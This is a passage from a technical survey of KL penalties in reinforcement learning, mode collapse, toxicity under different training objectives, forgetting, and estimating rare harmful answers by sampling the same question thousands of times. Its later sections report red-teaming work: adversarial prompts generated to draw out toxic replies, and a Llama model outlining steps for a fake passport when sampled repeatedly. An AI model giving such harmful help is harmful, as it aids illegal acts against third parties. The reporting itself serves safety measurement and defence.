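An answer that starts out rarer can overtake a common one only if its reward is higher by more than $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the common answer was at the start. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the more common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one a reward of 1. By this formula, the preference should switch to the rarer answer at a $\beta$ of about 0.132, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

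The same calculation shows how large an error in the reward would make harmful answers as likely as safe ones under a given penalty. If the reference model gives harmful answers with probability 0.001, the logarithm of the ratio of safe to harmful probability is about 6.9. The reward would then have to overrate harmful answers by 0.69 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 0.0069 if $\beta$ is 0.001.

### The optimum under a forward penalty

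Replacing the penalty with $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, q)$ changes the condition to

$$r(y) + \beta\, \frac{q_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q(y)} = \lambda$$

and the optimum to

$$q(y) = \frac{\beta\, q_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is always larger than the highest reward and in general has to be found numerically. An answer's probability now falls in inverse proportion to the gap between its reward and $\lambda$, much more slowly than it would under an exponential. Answers with equal rewards again keep their old ratio.

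GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward KL penalty does not minimise forward KL to any fixed target, so the trained model is not guaranteed to be mass-covering. Minimising forward KL to $p^*$ would require SFT on answers sampled from $p^*$, which are hard to obtain. Some methods approximate this by sampling many answers and training on those with high rewards.

The forward penalty can also produce a target that puts nearly all its probability on one answer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same optimum and bounds the total probability of every strategy except the one with the highest reward. If that strategy has reference probability $\nu$ and its reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least $\Delta$, the others together get at most $\beta(1-\nu)/\Delta$. With $\nu = 0.5$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, they get at most 0.5% of the probability,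 compared with 50% under the reference.

### One harmful answer under both penalties

Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers with probability 0.001. Harmful answers get a reward of 0, safe answers get 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Under the reverse penalty, the target probability of harm is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999\, e^{10}} \approx 0.000000045$$

Under the forward penalty, $\lambda$ has to satisfy

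$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.001}{\lambda} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.999}{\lambda - 1} = 1$$

which gives $\lambda \approx 1.0999$ and a probability of harm of $0.0001 / 1.0999 \approx 0.00009$. The forward penalty leaves about 2,000 times as much harm. In a million draws, it would produce about 91 harmful answers, while the reverse penalty would most likely produce none.

This gap comes from a difference in the penalties' strength, so it supports the hedging claim less than it appears to. When there are only two levels of reward, both penalties keep the original ratios between answers at the same level, so their targets can differ only in the total probability of harmful answers. Adjusting $\beta$ lets either penalty produce any total between zero and 0.001. A forward penalty with $\beta$ at about 0.000045 has the same target as the reverse penalty at 0.1, and a reverse penalty at about 0.42 has the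 same target as the forward penalty at 0.1. An experiment that uses the same $\beta$ for both therefore mostly compares a weak penalty with a strong one.

With more than two levels of reward, the penalties also differ in how strongly a lower reward reduces an answer's probability. The forward penalty barely distinguishes bad answers from terrible ones. Under it, with $\beta$ still at 0.1, the reward for a harmful answer would have to be about −2,200 to reduce the probability of harm to 0.000000045.

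The outcome depends even more on whether harmful answers get a lower reward than safe ones. In the table, $\beta$ is fixed at 0.1 and the reward for safe answers at 1, while the reward for harmful answers varies.

| Reward for harmful answers | Harm under the reverse penalty | Harm under the forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000045 | 0.00009 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000067 | 0.00017 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
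| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

If the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is harmful, neither penalty removes any harm, and RL can even increase it. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are useless and get a reward of 0, while the useful ones get 1, including the harmful answers, which make up 0.001 of the total. Removing the useless answers roughly doubles the share of everything else, and the harmful share rises to 0.0020 under the reverse penalty and 0.0019 under the forward penalty.

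In the last row of the table, the forward penalty does worse even though the reward is equally wrong for both. The difference is greater for answers that the reference model almost never gives. If the harmful answer starts with a probability of one in a billion and the reward overrates it by 0.5, its probability at the optimum is about 150 in a billion under the reverse penalty and 80% under the forward penalty. Forward KL barely penalises adding an answer that the reference model lacks. RL would rarely sample such an answer, so a real run might never find it. Still, the reverse penalty protects better against new behaviour that exploits a mistake in the reward.

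### Rewarding rare answers for being rare

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target directly. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that reach it, MARA picks the one that is most likely under the reference model as an anchor $z$. Every good answer then gets the reward

$$r(z) + \beta \log \frac{q_{\text{ref}}(z)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

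Under the reverse penalty, the extra term cancels a good answer's low reference probability, so all good answers have the same probability in the target distribution. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward.

In the clearest test, Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, had to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single number every time. With MARA, many runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format. MARA also improved diversity when the penalty was forward KL.

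The gains on open-ended questions were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chatbot conversations and counted how many distinct answers it gave in ten tries. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.88 after ordinary RL. MARA raised it to 4.14 with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA did not improve over ordinary RL on a measure of variety in meaning. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method.

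In all these experiments, the rewarded answers are in fact good. If the reward function fails to detect a harmful answer, MARA raises that answer's probability as it would a good one's. For example, if a safe answer has probability 0.999 and a harmful one has 0.001, and both score above the threshold, the MARA target gives each a probability of 0.5. Ordinary RL would have left the harmful answer at 0.001. The preference for common answers that makes ordinary RL repetitive also keeps undetected harmful answers rare.

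### The case against reverse KL

In *The Choice of Divergence*, however, Li and colleagues identify reverse KL as a primary cause of lost diversity in RL with automatic checks of correctness. In one test, they started with a model that wrote database queries in five styles. After GRPO training with a reverse-KL penalty, most of the model's 32 samples for each question used a single style, while a forward-KL version kept several.

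Their runs without any KL penalty complicate the diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B solved 75.0% of database tasks within 16 tries before training, but only 67.7% after GRPO with no penalty and 69.0% after DAPO, a variant that also has none. It solved 71.8% with the reverse KL penalty, so on tasks like the training data, the penalty preserved some of the ability that RL would otherwise have removed.

The reverse penalty did worse on other tasks. The table gives average mathematics scores when the model had between 8 and 64 tries at each problem. The database-trained model was tested on six benchmarks and the others on seven.

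| Model and training data | Before RL | GRPO, no penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, database queries | 60.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 | 61.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | 55.1 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 65.4 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

Forward KL did best of the three training methods in every row. For Llama, reverse KL did worse than no penalty. The formula for $p^*$ does not predict this, but it applies only to the prompts used in training.

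The forward-KL version does not test the forward-penalty formula, because the reward and the forward-KL term never applied to the same prompt. The forward-KL term trained the model on correct answers it had written before RL began, which Li and colleagues show amounts to replaying old examples. The replay may therefore account for some of the gains.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame reverse KL for mode collapse in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. Their method, DMPO, takes a group of the model's answers to a prompt and sets a target probability for each in proportion to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and a larger $\alpha$ makes the target flatter. It adds a term to the GRPO loss that moves the relative probabilities the model gives these answers towards the target. They tested it on hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, and scored each solution against a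 conventional solver's. DMPO averaged 43.9% on text problems and 43.1% on visual ones, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

These gains are hard to credit to forward KL. DMPO's target leaves out the reference model, and its extra term is a squared error, which Li, Li and colleagues chose because it was more stable than forward KL. On the visual problems, a version with Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 38.6%, almost the same as GRPO. DMPO also ended with lower entropy than GRPO, which Li, Li and colleagues interpret as more structured diversity.

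The target also matters more in the theoretical argument of *Beyond Mode Collapse* than the paper's conclusion suggests. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that without an entropy bonus, the target of standard RL puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. Forward KL towards that target would produce a model that gives only that answer. DMPO avoids this by using a flatter target, close to what GX-Chen and colleagues recommend.

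The two camps can both be right if they describe different situations. GX-Chen and colleagues study what happens when training reaches the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent its target, and attributes the resulting loss of diversity to reverse KL. A model trained toward a sharply peaked target loses diversity under any divergence, while one that fits a varied target poorly may lose more under reverse KL. Separating the two causes requires experiments that hold the target fixed, as f-DPG did.

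Labels in published comparisons can also be misleading. GRPO estimates its penalty from sampled tokens with a formula whose average value is the reverse KL, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) shows that the formula's gradient is that of forward KL. A run described as GRPO with reverse KL may therefore have used forward-KL updates, unless its developers changed the estimator.

### Collapse from expected reward alone

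Korbak and colleagues warned in 2022 that RL without a KL penalty makes a model's distribution collapse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism that involves neither direction of KL. Consider a simple model that chooses among a few outcomes, each with its own adjustable score. Let $a_i$ be the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. Following the gradient of expected reward changes the ratio between two outcomes at the rate

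$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{q_i}{q_j} = q_i a_i - q_j a_j$$

Each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more common one gains probability faster because the model samples it more often.

Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, and one wrong answer starts at 50%. Solving the equation shows that by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.1%, the split between the correct answers has moved from 60:40 to about 93:7. Every mixture of the two correct answers earns the same reward, so this shift comes from the path of training rather than from the objective.

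This conflicts with the result that answers of equal reward keep their old ratio, but only if both are meant to describe the same objective. A KL penalty with any positive $\beta$ makes the original 60:40 split the best one. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they call collapse inevitable regardless of KL regularisation. Their later statement that penalties oppose and soften collapse is easier to defend. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, moving from 93:7 back to 60:40 would improve the objective by only about 0.0003, so a weak penalty might take a very long time to undo the drift.

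The random-number experiment suggests that both mechanisms operate. The original model gave 1 a higher probability than 2, so the target should have done the same under either penalty. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but some settled on 2, and those cannot have been close to their target. MARA restored the balance in many runs by changing only the reward, so the target must matter too.

Sinha and colleagues saw a similar overshoot in a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A model that used all the paths equally would reach the first destination 83% of the time. A model trained with GRPO reached it almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also studies the loss of diversity with $\beta$ set to zero, so the KL penalty cannot be the cause.

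Part of the dispute is over what counts as preserving diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer keeps a probability above zero. A harmful answer with a probability of 0.000000045 would satisfy that condition. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and Li and colleagues measure how many problems a model solves in several tries. A model could meet the first standard and still do poorly on the other two.

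Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by how often it appears in the current group of samples, so that common outcomes don't gain probability faster than rare ones. Without a KL penalty, the probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards. They tested this on problems with a known set of valid solutions and measured what share of them a trained model could find.

| Task | GRPO (%) | GRPO with rescaled rewards (%) |
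|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Logical rules for genetic data | 9.5 | 60.7 |

Making probabilities proportional to reward is much riskier when some outcomes are harmful. If safe answers count as one outcome with a reward of 1, and harmful answers as another with a reward of 0.1, one answer in eleven ends up harmful, however rare harmful answers were at the start. With the same rewards, ordinary RL with a reverse KL penalty and a $\beta$ of 0.1 would reduce the harmful share from 0.001 to about 0.0000001. Sinha and colleagues warn more generally that greater diversity can preserve undesirable behaviour if the reward does not penalise it enough.

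## Toxic text under likelihood training and under reward training

The hedging claim, in short, is that mass-covering training preserves the training distribution, including its harmful parts. "The training distribution" could mean the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples or the reference model's outputs. These may contain very different amounts of toxic text (insults, threats and other abusive language), and each training objective preserves a different one.

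### What each objective preserves

Pretraining normally uses the same maximum-likelihood loss as SFT, so it minimises forward KL to its source text, much of which comes from the web. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) explains that this loss pushes a model to imitate the offensive parts of that text along with the rest. SFT instead fits the fine-tuning examples, which may contain nothing toxic. KL-penalised RL preserves the reference model's distribution except where the reward favours some answers over others.

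Suppose 2% of the sentences in the pretraining text are toxic and none of the fine-tuning examples are. A model that matched the pretraining text would write a toxic sentence 2% of the time, and a model that matched the fine-tuning examples would never write one. In RL with a reward that ignores toxicity, the target rate would be roughly that of the reference model. If SFT had lowered that model's rate only to 0.5%, the target would be about 0.5%, which matches neither dataset.

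SFT on clean data does not train a model to keep writing toxic text, so any toxic text it still writes afterward is left over from earlier training.

### Six ways of pretraining on the same text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether a different pretraining objective could stop a model from imitating toxic text. They trained each 124-million-parameter model from scratch for 3.3 billion tokens, using 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of text. The Detoxify classifier estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic, and the reward $R$ was the negative of that probability.

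To measure any loss of capability, they then trained each finished model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. A model with no pretraining scored 53.4.

| Objective | Treatment of toxic text | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | Learns it like any other text | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Learns it with a label meaning "bad" | 71.4 |
| Filtering | Discards documents with a high average toxicity | 71.0 |
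| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of its tokens | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight, relative to a predicted reward | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | 58.2 |

Each model then wrote 4,096 texts without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after plain likelihood training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. Filtering had the second-lowest average. Conditional training also scored lowest on Korbak and colleagues' measures of the most toxic texts, such as the expected maximum score among 25 samples. Their sampling settings excluded the least likely tokens, up to 10% of the probability at each step, so these scores probably understate the toxicity of unrestricted samples.

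Conditional training and filtering are both maximum-likelihood methods, so both minimise forward KL, as plain likelihood training does, but on different data. Filtering changes which documents the model learns from. Conditional training keeps the toxic sentences but puts a "bad" label before them and a "good" label before the others, and the trained model then generates text after a "good" label. The 13-fold reduction therefore came from changing the target distribution, with the direction of the divergence unchanged.

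Reward-weighted regression improved toxicity only slightly, and a short calculation suggests why. It multiplies the log-probability of each sentence $x^i$ by a weight that depends on the reward:

$$\sum_i e^{R(x^i)/\beta} \log q(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

where $x^{<i}$ is the text before the sentence. A model that fitted this objective perfectly would give each sentence a probability proportional to its probability in the data times $e^{R/\beta}$. This has the same form as the target of KL-penalised RL, with the pretraining text in place of the reference model, but the training minimises forward KL. Korbak and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 1, and the reward ran from −1 to 0, so even a sentence that was certainly toxic kept 37% of its weight. At that setting the target can lower the odds of toxic text by a factor of at most 2.7. A 13-fold reduction would need a $\beta$ of about 0.39. They had chosen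 $\beta$ in a search that also took capability into account, so a stronger weighting may have damaged the model too much.

Of the six objectives, only unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of toxic tokens. For each token in a toxic sentence, it adds $\log(1 - q)$ to the objective, where $q$ is the token's probability. This pushes the token's score down in proportion to $q$, so the push is almost absent for text the model rarely writes, a weakness that reverse KL shares.

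Unlikelihood training nonetheless resisted adversarial prompts best. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts designed to draw out toxic replies and build on the most successful ones for ten rounds. Replies to the most effective prompt had an average toxicity of 0.96 for the plain likelihood model, 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood. But the unlikelihood model became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, a task on which conditional training slightly beat plain likelihood. For every objective, the prompts were still becoming more effective when the search ended.

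In a further experiment, models that trained with plain likelihood for the first 50% or 90% of the tokens before switching to another objective were clearly more toxic than models that used conditional training from the start. They also scored worse on leaks of personal information, with 0.0018 for the best objective over the last half and 0.0023 for the best over the last tenth, compared with 0.0013 for conditional training throughout. The weak penalty that forward KL puts on leftover harm could explain these results, but a simpler possible explanation is that models that switched later received less feedback in total.

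These experiments don't compare likelihood training with ordinary RL. Korbak and colleagues tried fine-tuning with KL-penalised RL but left out the results because it was not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression come from the RL literature, but here they trained the model only on existing text, never on its own samples.

### Filtering toxic text in later models

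*Safety Pretraining* (2025), which builds on the result, notes that the 2023 models were tiny. Later work has made the case for removing toxic text less clear. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding toxic text from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data made the base model steadily more toxic. But when the experimenters steered the models away from toxicity, with a prompt or by adjusting their internal activations as they generated text, the models trained on more toxic text became less toxic than the others. The proposed explanation is that a model needs examples of toxicity to form a clear internal representation of it, which later training or steering can use.

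*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering training data durably removed specific scientific knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but it reports no such success with toxicity. A model can hardly lack the words for an insult, even if it lacks the knowledge to make a weapon. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, models trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text filtered out were sometimes easier to attack after safety fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data.

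Both results complicate a simple reading of the hedging claim, under which less harmful pretraining data should produce a less harmful finished model. That holds for the base model but not always after further training. The timing of safety data may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports a benefit from adding safety data at the start of pretraining or 20% of the way through, including in tests after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics.

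Developers now combine several of these methods, so the toxicity of the resulting model can't be attributed to one objective. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text, training a separate safety model with SFT and RL, and then transferring that model's behaviour to the final model by distillation on the final model's own samples.

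### Harmless examples that made models more toxic

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They made one pass through the data with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged.

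They then tested the models on 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were sentence openings sampled at random from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, 1,000 were severely toxic openings from the same collection, and 400 concerned race, gender, age and religion. The table gives the percentage of replies that a hate-speech classifier scored above 0.5. Microsoft had not released the base versions of its Phi models.

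| Model | Base model (%) | Developer's chat model (%) | After Dolly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models, and the change in Llama-2 was too small to distinguish from zero. On the severely toxic openings, Gemma-2B's toxicity rose from 1.5% to 14.6%.

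This toxicity cannot have come from the Dolly examples. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B ended close to the rates of their base models, as if fine-tuning had undone the developers' safety work. Lost safety work can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2B ended well above its base model's rate. Dolly may also have taught the models to continue whatever text they receive, including offensive sentences they would previously have declined.

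Hawkins and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, so the models always chose the most likely next token. Their figures therefore count prompts on which the model's default reply was toxic, and would miss toxic replies that a model gives once in a thousand tries. The rise is a change in the models' default replies, which is different from hedging, and it cannot be attributed to forward KL without an RL run on the same prompts.

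Models that other people had fine-tuned and published were just as hard to predict. An "uncensored" version of Llama-2 gave toxic replies to 10% of the prompts, but a version of Gemma-2-2B with a similar purpose did so for only 0.8%. Chinese and German versions of Llama-3.1 did not differ credibly from the original.

### Training on the worst cases

A model's average reward can be high even when a small share of its replies are toxic. Suppose one model earns a reward of 1 on 99% of its replies and −5 on the other 1%, while a second model earns 0.94 on every reply. Both average 0.94, so ordinary RL would score them equally apart from the KL penalty.

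Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates them by averaging only the worst outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le v_\alpha\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes considered and $v_\alpha$ is the highest reward in that share. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the CVaR is −5 for the first model and 0.94 for the second.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) built an RL method around this measure. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic text. In each round of RL, the model completes a batch of prompts and a reward model scores the results. Early rounds train on the whole batch, so that the model also learns from successful replies. Later rounds drop more and more of the high-scoring replies, until only the worst share $\alpha$ remains. The penalty is the usual reverse KL towards the SFT model, and its strength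 adjusts automatically to keep the KL near a chosen value.

The test prompts were openings from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, and from RealToxicityPrompts. The scores below cover only the worst prompts out of 5,000, and a higher score means less toxic text.

| Model | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| SFT on non-toxic text | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 1.69 | 2.56 |
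| Risk-averse RLHF | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The scores for both RL methods are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations below 0.08.

SFT on clean text reduced toxicity slightly on Jigsaw but increased it on RealToxicityPrompts. RL did much better on both, as the hedging claim predicts. But RL training scored the models' own replies for toxicity, while SFT used only clean examples, so the gap may be due to that feedback. Quark, a method that fine-tunes selectively to unlearn undesirable text, scored 2.59 on RealToxicityPrompts, about as well as ordinary RLHF, though on a larger version of GPT-2.

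The comparison between the two RL methods is cleaner because they shared the reward, the starting model and the direction of the penalty, and differed mainly in which replies they trained on. A developer can therefore reduce toxicity on the worst prompts without changing the divergence. The risk-averse model's replies were also about as varied as those from ordinary RLHF, by counts of distinct word sequences.

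On a third task, completing film reviews positively, the risk-averse method again scored higher, at −0.44 against −1.16, but the standard deviations were 0.51 and 0.37. With a 6-billion-parameter model, the scores were −1.11 and −1.51 in a single run. Training on a smaller share of the replies, by lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2, raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but made the model slightly worse at predicting good text, increasing its perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach so that users can adjust the level of caution after training.

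The "tail" in these results consists of hostile prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues generated one reply per prompt in each batch, so the lowest scores came largely from the hardest prompts. A model could improve on all of these prompts and still give a toxic reply once in a thousand tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates this risk by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference between the two versions.

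The choice of classifier also affects how heavy the tail of toxicity scores looks. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) scored replies from Llama 2 7B with two versions of Detoxify, using the original in place of human raters and a modified version as the machine rater. Both sets of scores had a long tail, but the original's was heavier. If a reward model similarly understates how toxic the worst replies are, training on its lowest-scoring replies will miss some of the worst. The same problem affects the 2023 pretraining experiments, which used Detoxify both to label the data and to judge the finished models.

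### How much of the old model survives

Studies of forgetting measure how much earlier ability a model loses when it learns a new task. They are relevant to toxicity because a training method that preserves old abilities may also preserve old faults.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They ran SFT and RL with dozens of settings each, and the RL had no KL penalty. As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial losses elsewhere.

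The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, q)$, the divergence of the trained model from the original, measured on prompts from the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. There, a network had to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. SFT on arbitrarily chosen correct labels caused more forgetting than RL, but SFT on the correct labels that required the least change to the network caused less. The forgetting therefore depended on the target labels rather than on the maximum-likelihood loss itself.

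Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with a reward of 1 or 0, RL ends at the always-correct model with the lowest $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{ref}})$. If any distribution is possible, that is the original model with its wrong answers removed. If the original model was right half the time, this KL is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. SFT that taught the same model to always give one particular answer, which it originally gave 1% of the time, would result in a KL of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.

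Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap on models with up to 8 billion parameters. After training on general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 38.5 percentage points on other tasks under SFT and nothing under RL. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 14.6 points under SFT and 0.2 under RL. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most cases. Models also forgot little under SFT when they wrote fresh training answers at the start of every pass through the data. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute RL's smaller losses to training on the model's own answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues do.

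*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a model of two behaviours, one old and one new, to explain why a mass-covering objective can cause more forgetting than a mode-seeking one. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data comes from the old behaviour, the best fit gives that behaviour a probability of $\lambda$, which is zero when the data contains no examples of it. Reverse KL barely disturbs the old behaviour, as long as the target still contains it and the two behaviours are far apart.

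*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) adds that SFT can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because the model also learns the examples' style, which can shift its earlier decisions. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B learned a new task faster with SFT than with RL, but that SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits behind its older abilities.

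If these results carry over to toxicity, they reverse the hedging claim. RL whose reward ignores toxicity would tend to preserve any toxic behaviour and safety training from the earlier model, while SFT would be more likely to disturb both. This is an inference from capability tests, since none of these forgetting experiments measured toxic text separately. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets but averaged the results with those for mathematics and other skills.

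*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its models learned to solve school mathematics problems under training settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. Their safety scores fell as their KL divergence from the starting model grew, though less so in larger models. That experiment measured the loss of good behaviour. A test of the inference would start from a model with a known rate of toxic replies, train it on mathematics with SFT and with RL until both versions solved equally many problems, and then compare their toxicity.

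Two papers also give reasons to doubt that RL preserves old behaviour so reliably. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a larger KL was correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation was based on only six models. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) studied adaptation to new instructions on two puzzle tasks and attributed much of SFT's apparent weakness to training on a single wording of the instructions. SFT matched or beat RL when its training examples included varied instructions and worked reasoning.

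Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks, one after another, and found that standard RL caused severe forgetting too. The usual KL penalty slowed learning without reducing the forgetting. They attribute this failure to the penalty covering only prompts from the current task, so that it limits forgetting on earlier tasks only when the prompts are similar. Likewise, a KL penalty on mathematics problems does not directly limit how a model completes an offensive sentence.

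## Rare harmful answers found by repeating the same question

Sampling one answer per prompt will miss most rare harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked each harmful question 10,000 times.

### Ten thousand answers per question

Angell and colleagues used the 313 harmful questions from the benchmark introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), without adding any wording designed to get past a model's safety training. Five open models, all trained to refuse such requests, answered each question once with greedy decoding (temperature 0) and then 10,000 times at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. A small judge model trained to grade answers scored each one from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the request, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 and above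 as harmful.

| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer (%) | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

For Olmo-3-7B, 0.3% is one question. In one sample, Llama-3.1-8B declined to explain how to make a fake passport. In another sample for the same question, it warned that this was illegal and outlined some general steps, and the judge scored that answer 0.75.

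If none of 10,000 sampled answers to the same question is harmful, the probability of a harmful answer could still be as high as about 0.0003, at 95% confidence.

### Why safety rankings reverse

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. With few samples, Llama gives harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen, but this reverses after about 1,000 samples per question. If question $i$ gets a harmful answer with probability $p_i$, the expected share of questions with at least one harmful answer in $k$ samples is the average of

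$$1 - (1 - p_i)^k$$

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10 questions out of 100, each with probability 0.2, and never to the other 90. Model B gives harmful answers to all 100 questions, each with probability 0.001. After one sample per question, A has failed on about two questions and B probably on none. After about 105 samples per question, each model has failed on about ten questions, and after 10,000, B has failed on all 100 and A still on only ten. A's average rate of harm is 2% and B's is 0.1%, so someone who asks a single question is safer with B.

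The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore measures how many questions sometimes get a harmful answer, but is little guide to how often they get one. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured both on 5,694 prompts from another safety benchmark. When they increased the samples per prompt from 5 to 150, Qwen 2.5 7B's average rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the average stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

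The hidden failures were partly predictable from the prompts. Among prompts with no failure in the first five samples, a classifier picked out a tenth that accounted for a quarter of Qwen's later failures. Rare failures are spread unevenly across harmful questions, so two training methods could produce the same average failure rate but distribute the failures very differently.

### One in a million at a million queries a day

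If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, a service with a million queries a day will produce one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

Over a week it is 99.9%. At a billion queries a day, the expected number is 1,000 a day.

This assumes that every query could produce the harmful answer, which is far too pessimistic when only a harmful question would draw it out. If one query in 10,000 is such a question, a million daily queries include 100 of them, and an answer with a one-in-a-million chance per harmful question appears about once every 27 years. But a user who asks the same question 1,000 times has a 9.5% chance of getting an answer whose probability is 0.0001 on each attempt.

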